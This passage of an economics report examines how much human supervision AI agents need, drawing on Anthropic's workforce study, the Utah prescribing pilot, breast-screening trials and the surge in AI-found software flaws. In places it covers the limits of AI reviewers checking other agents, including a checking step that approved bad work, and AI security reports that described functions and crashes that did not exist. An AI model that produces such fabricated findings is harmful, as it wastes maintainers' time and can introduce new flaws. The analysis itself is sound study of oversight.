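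The interviews are less helpful on how many jobs would exist without AI. Six start-ups estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many people to do the same work. By that estimate, a start-up with 20 employees would need 80. This does not mean AI destroyed 60 jobs, because without AI the start-up and its 20 jobs might not exist. Investors might never have funded a company of 80 people, or customers might have refused the prices it would have had to charge.

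## How much human supervision do agents need, and will it last?

After the claims firm adopts agents, supervision takes 1,000 of the 4,000 hours a month that people still work there. If those supervision hours grow with the number of claims, agents create lasting work. If the hours shrink as agents improve, the firm loses claims-handling jobs first and supervisory jobs later.

### What supervisors do

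A supervisor specifies the task, answers the agent's questions, reviews the result and takes responsibility for it. Better agents affect each of these differently.

Specifying a task means deciding what outcome the firm wants and what the agent may do to reach it. People still do most of this. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. But a firm can reuse good instructions, so it needs hardly any new ones once an agent has handled thousands of similar cases.

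Agents need human input less often as they improve. In 2025, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. If tasks had stayed the same length, people would have had to step in about half as often.

Taking responsibility for an agent's work means answering to customers, regulators or a court if the result is wrong. Review accounts for most of the time this takes. How much review a firm pays for depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm they cause and how long each check takes.

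### When a check is worth its cost

A firm gains from checking a piece of work if the check costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent:

**value of a check = error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × harm per error**

Suppose that a reviewer at the claims firm takes four minutes to check a claim, at a cost of $3, and catches 80% of errors. The table shows the value of checking one claim.

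| Agent's error rate | Harm of $200 per error | Harm of $5,000 per error | Harm of $100,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.00 | $200 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $1.60 | $40 | $800 |
| 0.1% | $0.16 | $4 | $80 |

Checking a small claim costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.9%. For claims where an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.08%. As the agent improves, the firm would therefore stop checking small claims long before large ones. If 2% of its 10,000 monthly claims are large and it checks only those, review takes 13 hours a month instead of 667.

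Some work is much harder to check. It takes a moment to confirm that a payment went to the right account, but a reviewer may have to read the whole file to judge whether a settlement was fair. If that takes 40 minutes, the check costs $30, which is worth paying on small claims only if the agent is wrong more than 19% of the time. A firm in that position will probably keep the work with people or accept the errors.

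An agent's error rate also depends on the task. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable for them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees move on to harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. Supervision of any particular task can shrink while total supervision stays high, because firms keep giving agents tasks that the agents can only just manage.

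### Anthropic's measurements of its own workforce

The most detailed figures on supervision come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October 2026. Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages, staff surveys and interviewers' scorecards with interviews of 17 employees.

Across the company, the ratio of interactive agent hours to employee hours had reached six to one by August 2026, but in the research organisation it was 19 to one. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, Wilmers and colleagues counted the time of all agents, including those that other agents had started, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for employees. If one agent starts ten others and they all run for an hour, the employee who started the first has added eleven agent hours. The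 ratio therefore measures how heavily people use agents, and is weak evidence of how much human labour the agents replace.

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, but employees did not spend 80% of their time answering them. For example, an agent that works for ten minutes and then waits 40 minutes for its user to leave a meeting has waited 80% of the time. Waiting matters to the firm only if somebody needs the result sooner, and Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Some of the burden comes from badly timed requests. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with minor problems as urgently as with serious ones.

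Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Reading time per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
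| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read could get through less than a tenth of this text. Much of it probably records intermediate steps that nobody needs to see, but engineers at Anthropic still can't review everything that agents write, so they have to rely on tests, samples, summaries and other agents.

Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These figures come from an automated classifier applied to a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It counted sessions in which people wrote instructions for agents, planned or reviewed other agents' work, built monitoring tools or documented working methods. Over a year, the number of written standing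 instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

These sessions don't include any supervision that people do without Claude, such as reading a result or discussing it with a colleague. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company is larger. Even among technical staff who manage nobody, the increase is 16%.

### Output per employee and the fall in junior hiring

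Output per person rose in every job the study measured. Dominguez reports that by mid-2026 engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many queries and legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts. Salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires.

Anthropic's revenue surged over the same months, so some of these gains may have come from customers' demand for its models. To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, counting adoption from the first month in which an engineer had at least five agent sessions. They measured how each person's output changed on adoption and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this measure, output rose markedly after adoption.

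They also compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds of code at the same rate. This suggests that agents did not gain speed by writing worse code, but reversals reflect only the faults somebody noticed. If engineers make five times as many changes at the same fault rate, they also have five times as many faults to find.

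According to the study, more code is not necessarily better code, and adoption was not random. Engineers may have adopted agents just as they started a project that suited agents. Of the study's numbers, Dominguez trusts the figure for commits least, and a commit can indeed change one line or a thousand.

The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. By mid-2026, only 6% of technical job advertisements were for junior posts. In other departments the junior share stayed at about a quarter, which makes it less likely that the company had started to prefer experienced people everywhere.

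Managers also connected the change to AI. In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began discussing a falling need for junior technical staff, and by April engineering and research had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a company survey that month, about one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

Meanwhile, Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring kept rising in absolute terms, according to the study as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56% because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster.

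These figures suggest that the number of junior technical employees went up. For every 1,000 employees Anthropic had a year earlier, it now has about 3,000. On that scale, its technical staff grew from roughly 610 to 1,680. The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of junior staff rose from about 130 to about 235. Had their share stayed at 21%, there would be about 350. The result is rough because the percentages do not all cover the same period, but it shows that a rapidly growing company can add junior jobs while offering far fewer of them than it once would have.

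The study's evidence only partly supports the view that experts get the work of supervising agents. Interviewers wrote more about candidates' autonomy and judgement than about their expertise in a particular field. One hiring manager wanted people who could move between fields, expecting AI models to remain good at some things and bad at others. Existing employees also moved into the new work. A product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website gave that job to AI in spring 2026 and started writing and testing prompts for Claude.

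### Conflicting accounts and outside criticism

Publications give different dates for when agents began to work more hours than employees. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez and the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, give March. Dominguez explains that the March date covers all agent sessions, including those that run without an employee directing them, whereas the six-to-one ratio in August covers only sessions that employees direct. May could be when the hours in directed sessions alone first exceeded employees' hours, but Bot Mutiny does not say which sessions it counts.

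Bot Mutiny also reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. The study's figure is 22% of interactive sessions, which could take up much more or much less than 22% of a working week. The same article reports that junior technical hires fell from "nearly 30%", but the study's figure is 27%. Hochstein writes that the share of non-engineers at Anthropic is dropping, citing a ratio of 17 engineers to each product manager as an example. But the passages Token Runner quotes show that technical staff now make up a smaller share of the company as a whole.

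Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that Anthropic's study was written from the viewpoint of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time. It published charts and totals without the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

A company that sells agents gains from reporting high output per employee. It gains much less from reporting that its agents spend most of a session waiting, or that it hires fewer beginners, so those findings deserve somewhat more trust. The managers' explanations for hiring less are weaker evidence, because managers may credit AI for decisions they would have made anyway. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University warned that bosses may do this when they make cuts in the wider labour market.

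Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while giving AI more of the programming. Hochstein agrees, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. Wilmers and colleagues concede that Anthropic's measures to protect its staff, such as share ownership and moves to other teams, don't help people the company never hires.

### When verification costs more than the work

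Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the strongest theoretical case that human checking will become more important. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and models improve, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because a person can read and judge only so much in a day. Agents can then do more and more work that is too expensive to check, so they expect verification, rather than intelligence, to limit economic growth.

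At the claims firm, the agent costs $2 a claim and a full check costs $3, so checking makes up 60% of the combined cost. If the agent's cost falls to 20 cents, checking makes up 94%. Further cuts in the agent's price would then barely reduce the combined cost, and the firm could handle more fully checked claims only if it found more reviewing time.

On this theory, the value of work depends on how easily people can measure its quality. AI takes over whatever work they can measure, including creative and analytical work, while income moves to those who can verify results or insure customers against errors. A junior reviewer who only compares an output with a checklist is therefore in a weak position, because the checklist makes the work measurable.

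Firms that are short of reviewers may leave work unchecked instead of hiring more. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this often makes sense for the firm while passing the risk on to others. Suppose an error costs $5,000, of which the claims firm bears $200 and the customer bears the rest. If 1% of claims contain an error, a check that catches 80% of errors prevents $40 of expected harm per claim. Only $1.60 of that harm would fall on the firm, so it skips the $3 check. The number of reviewers firms employ would then depend partly on who pays for mistakes.

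### Whether machines can do the checking

The theory assumes that people remain necessary for verification. Anthropic's engineers already show that output can far exceed what people could read if they accept other forms of checking, but it is hard to know how good those other forms are.

An AI reviewer is the obvious substitute for a human one, and employees at Anthropic already set up agents to review other agents' work. Suppose the claims agent gets 5% of small claims wrong and a second agent catches 80% of those errors. The error rate drops to 1% and the value of a human check falls from $8 to $1.60, so the firm would stop paying $3 for one.

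That calculation treats the two agents' mistakes as independent. If both misread the same policy clause, the second agent will approve the first one's error. Suppose the second agent misses half of the errors because it shares the first one's weaknesses, and catches 80% of the rest. The error rate then drops only to 3%, and a human check is worth $4.80, so the firm keeps its reviewers. The 44 faulty runs described earlier, in which a checking step approved bad work, show that such failures occur, but not how often. To replace human reviewers, a firm therefore has to know how much the agents' errors overlap, which it can learn only by having people check some of the work.

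Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem for some software. A proof checker is a simple program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. If it accepts the proof, nobody has to read the proof or trust the agent that wrote it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it had found. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4.

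This is a clear exception to the idea that human limits keep verification expensive. For these properties, the cost of verifying fell along with the cost of automating because agents could write the proofs. People still had to choose what to prove, so their job largely shifts from reviewing finished work to stating exactly what counts as correct. One result shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, and a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong premium.

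Little office work can be specified this precisely. Nobody can formally define a fair settlement or a tactful letter to a bereaved customer, and the consequences of a bad hiring decision may take years to appear. Verifying such work will probably stay expensive, as Catalini, Hui and Wu assume, but verification could become cheap quite quickly in programming, bookkeeping and other work with precise rules.

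### Utah's plan to reduce doctors' checks

Supervision can also shrink on a schedule. A state-approved pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

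A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Each stage gives some evidence about whether the next is safe. If the physicians find no errors in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A hundred faultless prescriptions would suggest a rate below 3%, and 500 would suggest a rate below 0.6%. This assumes that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. They would learn little from even 500 cases about a harmful mistake that happens once in 10,000 prescriptions, which is one reason to start with skin creams rather than stronger drugs.

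The move to sampling matters most for jobs. If a physician needs three minutes to check a prescription, checking 1,000 a week takes 50 hours, and checking 10,000 takes 500. But the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the number of cases it is drawn from. A weekly sample of 100 takes five hours to check and is about as precise for 10,000 prescriptions as for 1,000. If supervisors check a fixed sample, the service can grow tenfold without taking more of their time.

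Utah's schedule suits a narrow task with many similar cases and little potential for harm. A law firm that uses agents for a dozen very different lawsuits a year would never collect 500 comparable results, so it couldn't justify reducing its checks the same way.

### Liability, the law and unfinished work

Liability gives firms a reason to keep people involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

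Liability makes each check more valuable by raising the harm that a firm bears for each error. A claims firm that has to pay the full $5,000 for an error would check claims that it would leave unchecked if it paid only $200. But the firm could also buy insurance or set money aside for compensation, and either will be cheaper than employing reviewers if agents become accurate enough. Liability therefore does most to preserve human supervision where errors are expensive and agents still make a fair number of them.

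The law can require oversight even where a firm would save money without it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not ordinary insurance claims handling.

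These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses such as recruitment and credit, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

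The Act requires human supervision but does not guarantee many jobs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, it does not specify how many supervisors are needed or how long they must spend on each decision. A bank could in principle meet the requirement with a small, well-trained team overseeing a very large number of credit decisions.

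People also stay involved because agents still cannot finish much of the work alone. Google DeepMind is one of the companies best placed to automate programming. AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

The 88% figure includes every change a person contributed to, whether they wrote one sentence of guidance or worked on it for two days. If the average contribution fell from two hours to 20 minutes, the share would stay at 88%, but human time per change would fall by more than four fifths. The figure is good evidence that DeepMind still needs programmers. To show how many it will need, the company would have to publish the hours they spend on each change.

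### Which supervision is likely to last

Supervision is temporary where firms check an agent's work mainly because they don't yet know how reliable it is. Each correct result makes the next check less useful, and a firm with thousands of similar cases can measure the error rate and then check only a sample. Supervision lasts longer where cases differ too much for past results to predict new ones, where nobody can say precisely what a good result is, or where a single error does great harm. It also lasts where the law requires a person, whatever the agent's record.

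Supervision work that lasts may still grow much more slowly than output. Suppose the claims firm's 1,000 hours of supervision are split as in the table. The agents then improve until they ask half as many questions per claim, and the firm checks only a monthly sample of 300 claims plus the 2% of claims that are large.

| Supervision hours a month | Now, 10,000 claims | Better agents, 10,000 claims | Better agents, 20,000 claims |
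|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating instructions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Answering agents' questions | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewing claims | 670 | 33 | 47 |
| Taking responsibility and reporting to insurers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 263 | 377 |

Better agents reduce supervision from the work of about six full-time employees to fewer than two. Doubling the number of claims then adds less than one full-time employee's work. The division of hours is invented, but the result would be similar in any firm where most supervision time is spent reviewing routine cases.

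A firm whose agents keep taking on unfamiliar work would need more people. If the claims firm started to handle disputed injury claims, it would have to write new instructions, answer more questions and go back to checking every case. One customer that Anthropic interviewed planned to cut its hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an agent. That plan makes sense only if the documents the company receives stay much like the ones the agent already handles.

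## Does agent output create further work for people?

An agent can create follow-on work for people who never supervise it. If it screens far more insurance claims for fraud than staff could, it finds more suspicious ones, and somebody has to investigate them.

It can arise in any process with several stages. When one stage becomes cheap, more cases go through it and reach the next:

**human hours at the next stage = cases at the first stage × share passed on × human hours per case passed on**

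Suppose staff at the claims firm used to screen 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims for fraud. Screening took ten minutes a claim, and 50 of them then needed a two-hour investigation each. An agent now screens all 10,000 and finds the same proportion suspicious.

| | Investigations a month | Human hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screen 1,000 claims | 50 | 267 |
| An agent screens 10,000 claims | 500 | 1,000 |
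| The same, but agents also investigate, leaving people 12 minutes a case | 500 | 100 |
| The same, but insurers pay for only 100 investigations | 100 | 200 |
| The same, but only 140 cases involve enough money to be worth investigating | 140 | 280 |

Human work rises almost fourfold in the second row only because people still do the next stage, someone pays for the extra work, and the extra cases are worth acting on. Each of the last three rows removes one of these conditions, and the firm then needs less human work than at the start, or only slightly more.

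### Interviews by an AI voice agent

In recruitment, an agent can interview any number of applicants while people still choose whom to hire. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this arrangement with about 70,000 applicants. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was filling 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

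Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Their main results compare the first two groups, which total 53,660 applications, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). In every group, human recruiters assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also gives increases of 18% in job starts and 17% in the number of people who stayed at least 30 days. The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel conclude from the transcripts that the AI's interviews were more consistent and brought out more information relevant to hiring.

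Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. But recruiters no longer had to conduct the interviews. If an interview takes 15 minutes and reviewing it takes five, a recruiter spends 20 minutes on each applicant. With an AI interviewer and twice the reviewing time, the recruiter spends ten. The firm would have to interview twice as many people to need the same number of recruiter hours.

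The experiment does not show whether a firm would do so, because it changed who conducted the interviews, not the number of applicants. It also does not show how many recruiters the firm employed afterwards. The extra job starts are weak evidence of new jobs, since better interviews can fill existing vacancies faster without adding jobs. If new employees stay longer, the firm also has fewer vacancies to fill later, so recruiters have less work.

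Applicants' time can also limit how much agent output reaches recruiters. In *Better Together* (2025), another recruitment experiment, an AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of those invited completed it. Recruiters received a report on each applicant who completed it, in addition to the usual résumé.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Follow-on work is easier to trace in medicine, where trials record what happens to patients after a scan. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI support. The AI is a detection tool, not an agent, because it analyses images and people do everything that follows.

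With AI support, a single radiologist could read about 90% of the breast screening examinations, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while cancers detected rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI support and 2.0% without it.

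Applied to 100,000 women, these rates give roughly the following numbers:

| | Standard screening | Screening with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 200,000 | 112,000 |
| Women recalled for tests | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Cancers detected | 500 | 640 |

If a reading takes one minute, AI support saves about 1,470 hours of radiologists' time. The 200 extra recalls would use up that time only if each took more than seven staff hours. The rise in recalls may also be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an 8% rise, with a confidence interval from a 1% fall to a 17% rise.

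Treating the 140 additional cancer patients could easily take more than the 1,470 hours the radiologists saved, which is about ten and a half hours per patient. Surgeons, nurses and pathologists would do that work, rather than the radiologists who read screening images. Some of it would have arisen anyway, because doctors would have found some of these cancers later. In the trial, women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

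The trial counted readings, recalls and cancers but not jobs, so it does not show whether a hospital with more patients to treat would hire a surgeon or have a longer waiting list.

In Danish breast cancer screening, AI support reduced radiologists' workload by 33.5% and raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Recalls still fell by about a fifth, because fewer false alarms meant fewer healthy women needed further tests. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes differences in results between programmes to where each sets the threshold for suspicion and how it settles disagreements, not to the algorithm. A better first stage can therefore reduce the work at the next one, and managers have some control over whether it does.

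### The flood of software flaws

The follow-on work that agents create is most visible in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or stop it working. When someone reports one, the software's maintainers have to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a patch and warn users.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they together found more than ten thousand serious ones within about a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers. The number of serious flaws (those rated high or critical) fell at each stage that needed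 people.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because certain maintainers preferred to receive them immediately. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026).

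Anthropic says that human capacity is the bottleneck and that some maintainers asked it to slow down. It also says the number of patches looks low because most of the reports were recent and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

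Total vulnerability disclosures also point to a large increase in work. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That count includes flaws found without AI. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities in one monthly update.

The value of fixing all these flaws depends partly on whether attackers would exploit them. In the first half of 2026, vulnerabilities found by AI were as likely to be exploited as others, according to an analysis by the company VulnCheck in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Firms therefore have no obvious reason to ignore a flaw just because AI found it.

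### How much of the patching AI does

AI has started to take over the patching too. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after it launched its Claude Security tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They worked faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers or coordinate disclosure.

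There appears to be no public count of the share of patches that AI writes, and that share could be a poor guide to how much human work remains. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a vulnerability report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. If assessment takes six hours and the fix takes one, a tool that writes every patch saves only a seventh of the work.

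Some of the remaining work is testing patches and installing them safely. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. Hendrix and Faler report that the outages suggest the rush to patch is breaking things, so faster patching may create more repair work.

### Who pays for the repairs

Bank of America is a clear case of follow-on work leading to paid work. In the second quarter of 2026, it brought in about 1,000 contractors to help some 3,000 technical staff fix flaws that Mythos and other models had found. The contractors do not count towards the bank's permanent headcount (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) describes the arrangement as temporary.

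Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, expects the cost to fall once the initial backlog is gone, according to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). The bank put the cost at more than $200 million, but that figure also includes work on its controls against money laundering, so it does not show how much the AI-related repairs cost.

The same bank was reducing its staff elsewhere. *Bank of America's CEO Told Employees 'You Don't Have to Worry'* (Small, 2026) reports that in April Moynihan credited AI with eliminating 1,000 positions through attrition. CBINEWS mentions a cut of about 3,000 posts but gives no figure for how many were due to AI. A study of permanent headcount alone would therefore record the losses and miss the contractors.

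Work on old flaws will eventually run out, because they existed before AI found them and each needs fixing only once. Lasting jobs depend on how fast developers add new flaws, and AI coding tools may lead them to keep adding more. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report, says the tools increase both security debt (known weaknesses that remain unfixed) and the work of updating software components.

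Open-source projects face the same surge with less money than a bank has to handle it. By May 2026, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers.

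The curl maintainers refused all new vulnerability reports in July 2026 while continuing to support paying customers. Stenberg (2026) thought the pause might persuade worried companies to become customers, but none did. The maintainers caught up on other work, took some holiday and resumed accepting reports in August. The extra reports had created plenty of work worth doing, and the release planned for 14 October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious.

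### When an organisation limits the flow

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also limited submissions, allowing each author at most five for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also reports that the previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each. Despite the new limit, the public list in November 2026 showed 1,665 submissions for 2027.

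If each paper needs three reviews, the roughly 865 additional papers require about 2,600 more reviews. Academic conferences generally rely on unpaid reviewers, so this work does not create paid jobs the way a backlog at a bank might.

The other new rules make the list of submissions public, with authors' names, and require every paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. This may deter authors from submitting proofs they don't understand, which would spare reviewers from discovering the problem later. STOC also let authors opt in to a one-time automated review of their papers for its 2026 edition, and both authors and reviewers may use AI for 2027.

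If an agent produces twice as many sales leads as a firm's staff can follow up, the firm can hire salespeople, have another agent make the first call, or tell the agent to pass on only the best leads. Hiring is the most expensive option unless the extra leads bring in enough money to cover the salaries.

### Useful work and clean-up

Some of the work that agents create for people exists only because the agents' output is bad. Investigating a reported software flaw that doesn't exist takes paid hours, just as repairing a real one does, but only the repair makes the software safer. A firm gains nothing from investigating false reports and will try to eliminate that work.

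Early AI-written security reports to the curl project often described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. In February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, which removed one reason to send false reports. From March the reports became much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of them proved to be real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, and that many more identified ordinary bugs.

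Stenberg has also checked individual AI scans finding by finding, which gives a direct measure of how much output was useless. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted 45 findings from one AI scan:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only four of the 45 were worthless. The wrong one recommended a change that would have introduced the weakness it warned about, so a maintainer who trusted it would have created more clean-up work. Mythos did worse, reporting five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of investigation, the maintainers concluded that one was a vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

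These counts cover one well-run software project, and they measure findings rather than time. In his October talk, Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including the cost of fixing anything.

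If 9% of those findings were worthless, as in the OSS-Scanner test, clean-up would take about 160 of the 1,780 hours. If 80% were worthless, it would take more than 1,400. Payroll would be the same in both cases, but in the second the firm would have a strong reason to buy a better scanner and stop paying for most of the hours.

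## Do new duties become new jobs?

When AI agents bring new work into a firm, the firm can create a new job for it or assign it to existing employees. For example, an insurer might advertise for a full-time reviewer of the AI agents' decisions, or it might ask its claims handlers to spend the last hour of each day checking them.

A separate job makes most sense when the work is full-time and needs skills that existing staff lack. A firm may also want to keep whoever checks the work apart from whoever does it. For example, many accounts departments don't let one person both enter a payment and approve it.

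The table applies these conditions to the claims firm's 1,000 monthly hours of supervision, counting 160 hours as a full-time post.

| Supervision duty | Hours a month | Full-time posts | What the firm would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating instructions | 80 | 0.5 | Give it to an experienced claims handler, or share a specialist with another department |
| Answering agents' questions | 200 | 1.3 | Leave it with claims handlers, who know the rules |
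| Reviewing claims | 670 | 4.2 | Create reviewer posts if it wants independent checks |
| Taking responsibility and reporting to insurers | 50 | 0.3 | Add it to a manager's job |

Reviewing is the only new duty with enough work for several jobs, and that work may not last. Once the firm mostly checks samples, reviewing drops to 33 hours a month, a fifth of one job. A manager who expects this drop has good reason to use existing staff instead of hiring reviewers.

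Creating separate supervisory posts would not change how many people the firm needs. Its 4,000 hours of human work would occupy 25 people whether six of them supervise full-time or all 25 spend a quarter of their time supervising. But separate posts can affect who gets the work, because the firm might hire from outside to fill them. They also make the work visible in job advertisements, which often omit duties added to existing jobs.

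An insurer a tenth of this size would have about 100 hours of supervision a month, which is less than one full-time job. Separate supervision jobs should therefore appear first at large firms.

Requiring a person to approve AI's work doesn't necessarily create a new job. CNA's *Most firms now use AI in HR processes* (2026) reports on a Singapore National Employers Federation survey in which employers required human sign-off 85% of the time when they used AI in human resources. In hiring, a manager who already chose between applicants can give that sign-off.

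### New tasks in Danish workplaces

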